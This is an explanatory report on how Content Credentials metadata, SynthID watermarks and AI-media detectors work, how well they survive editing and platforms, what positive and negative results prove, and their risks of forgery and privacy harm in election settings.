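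Content Credentials are a signed record attached to a file. When a provider's model makes the waiting-room picture, the provider's software writes a manifest, a list of statements such as which company's tool made the picture and when. It also computes a hash of the picture, a value that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the manifest with a secret key. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how software checks the record later. The software looks for a signed manifest, confirms that the signer's certificate is on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches.

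If all of this succeeds, a viewer knows that the named signer made those statements about this file. The statements are only as reliable as the signer, and they describe the file's history, not whether the events it shows took place. Uploading a picture, resizing it or taking a screenshot can remove or break the metadata that holds this record, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

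SynthID puts a watermark in the pixels or sound of generated media. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the image version, which they built at Google. After a model generates an image, one neural network adds the watermark by changing the image in a way people can't see. A second network, the detector, examines any image and scores how likely it is to contain the watermark. Google trains the system on both clean and altered copies so that the detector learns to find the watermark in damaged images. The detector reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold causes fewer false alarms but makes the detector miss more watermarked images.

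The watermark can also carry a short message. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits, enough for a reference number but not for a history of edits. A detected watermark shows that a participating company's AI probably generated or edited the media, but not that the copy is unchanged. If someone writes a false caption across the waiting-room picture, the watermark will probably still be there.

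Providers combine metadata and watermarks because metadata holds more information and watermarks last longer. Young and colleagues recommend linking them by having the watermark contain a reference number for a copy of the manifest in the provider's database. A checker can then recover the manifest after a platform has stripped it from the file. The team listed 60 combinations of results from metadata, watermarks and fingerprints (codes that a provider computes from its output and stores for comparison). Only 20 justified high confidence, and in all of them the checker found a manifest whose hash matched the file.

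A cropped copy fails that test even if its watermark is intact. Young and colleagues would generally show the public only high-confidence results and leave the weaker ones to investigators. This would prevent some false accusations, but voters mostly see cropped and compressed copies, and many of those would carry no notice. Microsoft helped found C2PA, which may partly explain their report's preference for signed metadata.

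### Detectors that guess from the media alone

Some detectors don't need a mark. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector looks for statistical traces common in AI-generated videos, then gives each frame a score and the whole video a probability of being synthetic. It can therefore flag a clip from an altered open-weight model that adds no watermark. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, had mixed results with the demonstration version.

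Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable than watermarks, and expect detection to get harder as generators improve. Google sells a watermark, so it has an interest in this view. But the team also points out that even a detector that was always right about whether AI made a clip wouldn't necessarily identify whose model made it. A journalist checking the hospital clip might therefore not know which company to ask about it.

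### From the generator to the viewer

Even if the consultant adds a visible notice to the waiting-room picture and does nothing to hide where it came from, the picture may never have had an invisible watermark. Gowal and colleagues note that a provider can choose not to watermark images that are hard to mark invisibly, such as nearly uniform ones. Some AI edits to real photographs are also too small to mark, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, according to Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025).

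The consultant next opens the picture in an editing program. A program that supports Content Credentials can record the changes and sign the file again. Other programs may discard the manifest, or keep it with a hash that no longer matches. With video, the editor may use only four seconds of the hospital clip in a thirty-second advertisement. Google's detector can still help because it flags the segments that carry the watermark.

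Advertising systems typically produce several versions of each advertisement in different shapes and sizes, which can cut off a notice near the edge and may discard the metadata. These systems can also add marks. Since November 2025, images that Google's Nano Banana Pro model generates inside Google Ads have carried C2PA metadata, according to *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). Nobody seems to have measured how often marks survive advertising systems. If a campaign prints the picture on a flyer, the printed copy carries no metadata.

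Social networks usually recompress uploaded files. They also decide whether to look for marks, whether to tell users about them and whether to keep them in downloaded copies. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on the C2PA standard, told the online publication Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally. California will require large platforms to show it from January 2027.

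Finally, a viewer may overlook the platform's label, or photograph her screen and send the photo to a friend. The friend's copy has none of the original metadata and may have no readable watermark. The EBU found that SynthID's detector missed a photo of a screen showing a Google AI image.

### How well the marks last

Gowal and colleagues added SynthID watermarks to 10,000 photographs and then altered them in 30 everyday ways, including cropping, compression, filters and added text. They set the detector to wrongly flag about 0.1% of unmarked images. It found the watermark in 99.98% of the altered images when the strength of each change was random, and in 99.72% when each change was at its most severe. The best competing system found its watermark in 83.37% of images under the severe changes. Combining severe changes lowered SynthID's rate to 98.06%.

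The message inside the watermark was more fragile. Under the same severe combinations, the detector read 89.46% of the bits correctly, which leaves about 14 errors in a 136-bit message unless the provider adds error correction. A checker may therefore detect an image's watermark but fail to recover the reference number that leads to the image's manifest.

These results come from Google's own tests of the version it offers to partners, and they cover only still images. No comparable measurements for video or audio seem to be public. Independent checks of other systems have been less encouraging. According to the EBU, Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

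Young and colleagues write that skilled attackers can remove even the most robust invisible watermarks. They cite 2025 research that removed watermarks from images and audio almost perfectly with little loss of quality, though these may not have included SynthID's. The Microsoft team thinks current technology can't make marks as durable as California's act calls for. Watermarks are therefore good evidence of a picture's origin when a consultant doesn't care who learns it, but not when the consultant has hired an expert to hide it.

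### Whether platforms label marked media

Indicator ran the first large audit of platform labels in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label media from their own generators.

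In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether a file was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and the device used to upload it.

Many of the failures came from companies using different kinds of metadata. IPTC explains that LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the simpler field that Meta uses, so it recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds but couldn't interpret Google's more complex C2PA records. Instagram read only the simpler field. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. The audit therefore suggests that platforms could label far more marked media without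 new technology if they and the AI companies agreed on which metadata to use.

Both audits took place before the Californian and European marking duties began in August, so the rates may have risen since. Indicator uploaded ordinary posts, and platforms may treat advertisements differently.

### Multiplying the losses

Even moderate losses at each step add up. Suppose the waiting-room picture's metadata has an 80% chance of surviving the editing program and an 80% chance of surviving the campaign's advertising or scheduling system. Suppose also that half of viewers notice a platform's label. These three figures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured them for political media. The labelling rates come from Indicator's March audit. On YouTube, the share of viewers who notice a label would be:

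0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16

| Platform | Share of AI media labelled in March 2026 | Chance that the picture gets a label | Share of viewers who notice one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 43% | 21% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 32% | 16% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 21% | 11% |
| Instagram | 14% | 9% | 5% |

The calculation has no separate step for the generator because the audit's rates already include files that the generator failed to mark properly. Some results also differ greatly from the platform averages. If the picture came from OpenAI, whose files YouTube always labelled in the audit, the chance of a label on YouTube would be 64% and the share of viewers who notice it would be 32%. The calculation assumes that platforms rely on metadata, that the losses are independent, and that the campaign doesn't remove anything on purpose. If the campaign strips the metadata, the first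 figure and all the others fall to zero.

The invisible watermark does much better. If editing, the advertising system and the platform each did as much damage as the severe single changes in Google's test, the detector would still find the mark in about 99% of copies (0.9972³). If each did as much damage as the severe combinations of changes, it would find the mark in 94% (0.9806³). The true figures are probably lower, because a mark weakened by one step is easier for the next to destroy. Even so, most of the loss in this example occurs because platforms and viewers miss information that is still there, so a journalist who suspects the picture can often recover what voters never saw.

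### What a positive result establishes

On 9 June 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted an image of what appeared to be a female version of James Talarico. PolitiFact reported Gemini's finding that "most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI" (Tuquero). If correct, the finding is useful because Abbott's followers can't tell from the post which software its maker used.

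The finding doesn't identify the maker, who could have been one of Abbott's staff or a stranger whose picture he reposted. It also doesn't show whether the picture began as a real photograph, whether anyone believed it, or whether Abbott broke the law. He posted it almost five months before the election, well before the Texas ban applied. A mark is evidence of how someone made a file, but whether the file is deceptive or illegal depends on facts outside it. For example, the waiting-room picture could carry a perfect watermark and still appear in a lawful advertisement with a clear notice.

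Gemini's answer is also less direct than that of Google's separate detector, which reports only whether it found a watermark. Gemini checks for the watermark but also uses "its own reasoning", according to Kohli and Richardson, so its wording may go beyond what the watermark supports. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, goes a little too far in writing that a SynthID watermark almost guarantees that AI generated the file, because AI may instead have edited a real one.

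A detector can also report a watermark in a file that has none. Google describes such errors as very rare but publishes no error rate for its public detector, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). People make about a million verification requests a day across Google's tools. If all of those files were unmarked and the error rate were the 0.1% from Google's experiment, the tools would wrongly report about 1,000 watermarks a day. A false report about a genuine recording of a candidate could do a lot of harm in the last week of a campaign.

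### Why a negative result proves little

OpenAI's tool may find no marks in the hospital clip's soundtrack even if an OpenAI model made it, because the model may predate the marks or the copy may have lost them. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* therefore tells users to treat that result as a lack of evidence, not as proof that a human made the file.

When a detector finds no mark in a clip, the result should change a journalist's mind only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the clip is AI-generated, and that the detector would find a mark in 40% of AI-generated clips like it. If it finds none, the chance falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or about 38%. If deceptive clips seldom come from tools that add marks, and the detector would catch only 10% of them, the chance falls only to 47%. The clips that matter most in an election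 are probably closer to the second case.

A campaign can exploit this misunderstanding by publishing a screenshot of the negative result as proof that its clip is real. Journalists who report a negative result should therefore name the companies whose marks the tool can read.

### The public verification tools

OpenAI opened its verification page for images in May 2026 and added audio at the end of July. The page reports each kind of mark separately. The guide's sample result shows trusted Content Credentials in a picture but no watermark, so a user who read only the second line would draw the wrong conclusion. If the metadata is intact, the tool may also give the model and the time of creation. The developer version accepts at most 60 seconds of audio, which is enough for most radio advertisements but not for a whole speech. Neither version accepts video, so some journalists check still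 frames instead, according to the EBU.

Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in early October, about four weeks before the midterms. It accepts images, video and audio, but users must sign in and can check only a limited number of files a day. It reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Apple is due to join them, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. ElevenLabs has also begun to add SynthID, but the detector is not listed as reading its marks, so a negative result is weak evidence that a voice is not cloned.

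Meta and TikTok have separate tools for their own marks, and many providers had no such tools when their legal duties began. In August, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen large providers and found dedicated public detectors for only six. In their tests, only one of the six correctly identified every image from its own company's generator.

Fact-checkers still need one tool that reads every provider's marks, and the European code's deadline for linking detectors is February 2027. Google's detector partly meets this need, but it depends on competitors adopting Google's watermark. A combined tool also has to limit false alarms. If it ran thirteen independent detectors that each wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked files, it would wrongly flag about 1.3% of them overall. It should report which company's mark it found so that the fact-checker can ask that company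 to confirm it.

### Forged marks

Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can make a trivial AI edit to it, which adds a genuine mark without any forgery. Young and colleagues suggest that verification pages show where the edits are and, if possible, a small copy of the original. A voter could then see that AI had changed a patch of wall and not the candidate's face.

Forgers can attach false credentials to an AI image so that it appears to come from a camera. Signatures make this harder, but a forger with a stolen signing certificate could still do it until the organisations that maintain the list of trusted signers learn of the theft and remove the certificate. Anyone can change the date in ordinary unsigned metadata, so a platform that displays it could present an old photograph of a riot as current.

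Google designed SynthID so that a watermark copied from one image shouldn't work on another. Gowal and colleagues suggest accepting a watermark as genuine only if the image also matches a fingerprint in the provider's records. That would be sensible before anyone relied on a watermark in court, but the provider would have to store a fingerprint of everything it generates, and the risk of false matches grows as more are stored.

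Public detectors make it somewhat easier to forge or remove marks, because an attacker can use them to check whether an attempt has worked. Google's ban on automated bulk checks helps prevent this, but it also hinders researchers who want to measure error rates, so they need separate access.

### Tracing a file to a user

If the opponent finds OpenAI's mark on a picture of herself, she learns which company's tool made it but not who used the tool. OpenAI tells people not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a detection result. To identify the consultant, she would have to obtain the company's records, probably through a court.

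This limit comes more from policy than from technology. Thirty-four bits are enough to distinguish 17 billion accounts, and Google's partner watermark holds four times as many, so a provider could put an account number in every picture. That would help the opponent, but it would also let a governor's staff try to find out who drew him as a tyrant, especially if the detector showed the number to everyone. Young and colleagues think a record should contain a person's identity only if that person deliberately includes it.

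Signed metadata poses a related risk to people who sign their own work, such as a photographer at a protest, because the certificates used for signing can identify them. Microsoft has published a prototype that lets others verify a signature without learning who signed.

People who check a file with Google's or OpenAI's tools also share it with the company. Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a fingerprint of each for 24 hours. OpenAI excludes checks made through its developer service from its "Zero Data Retention" option. A journalist with a leaked recording of a candidate may not want to send it to either company, even though a check might be the quickest way to find out that it is fake.
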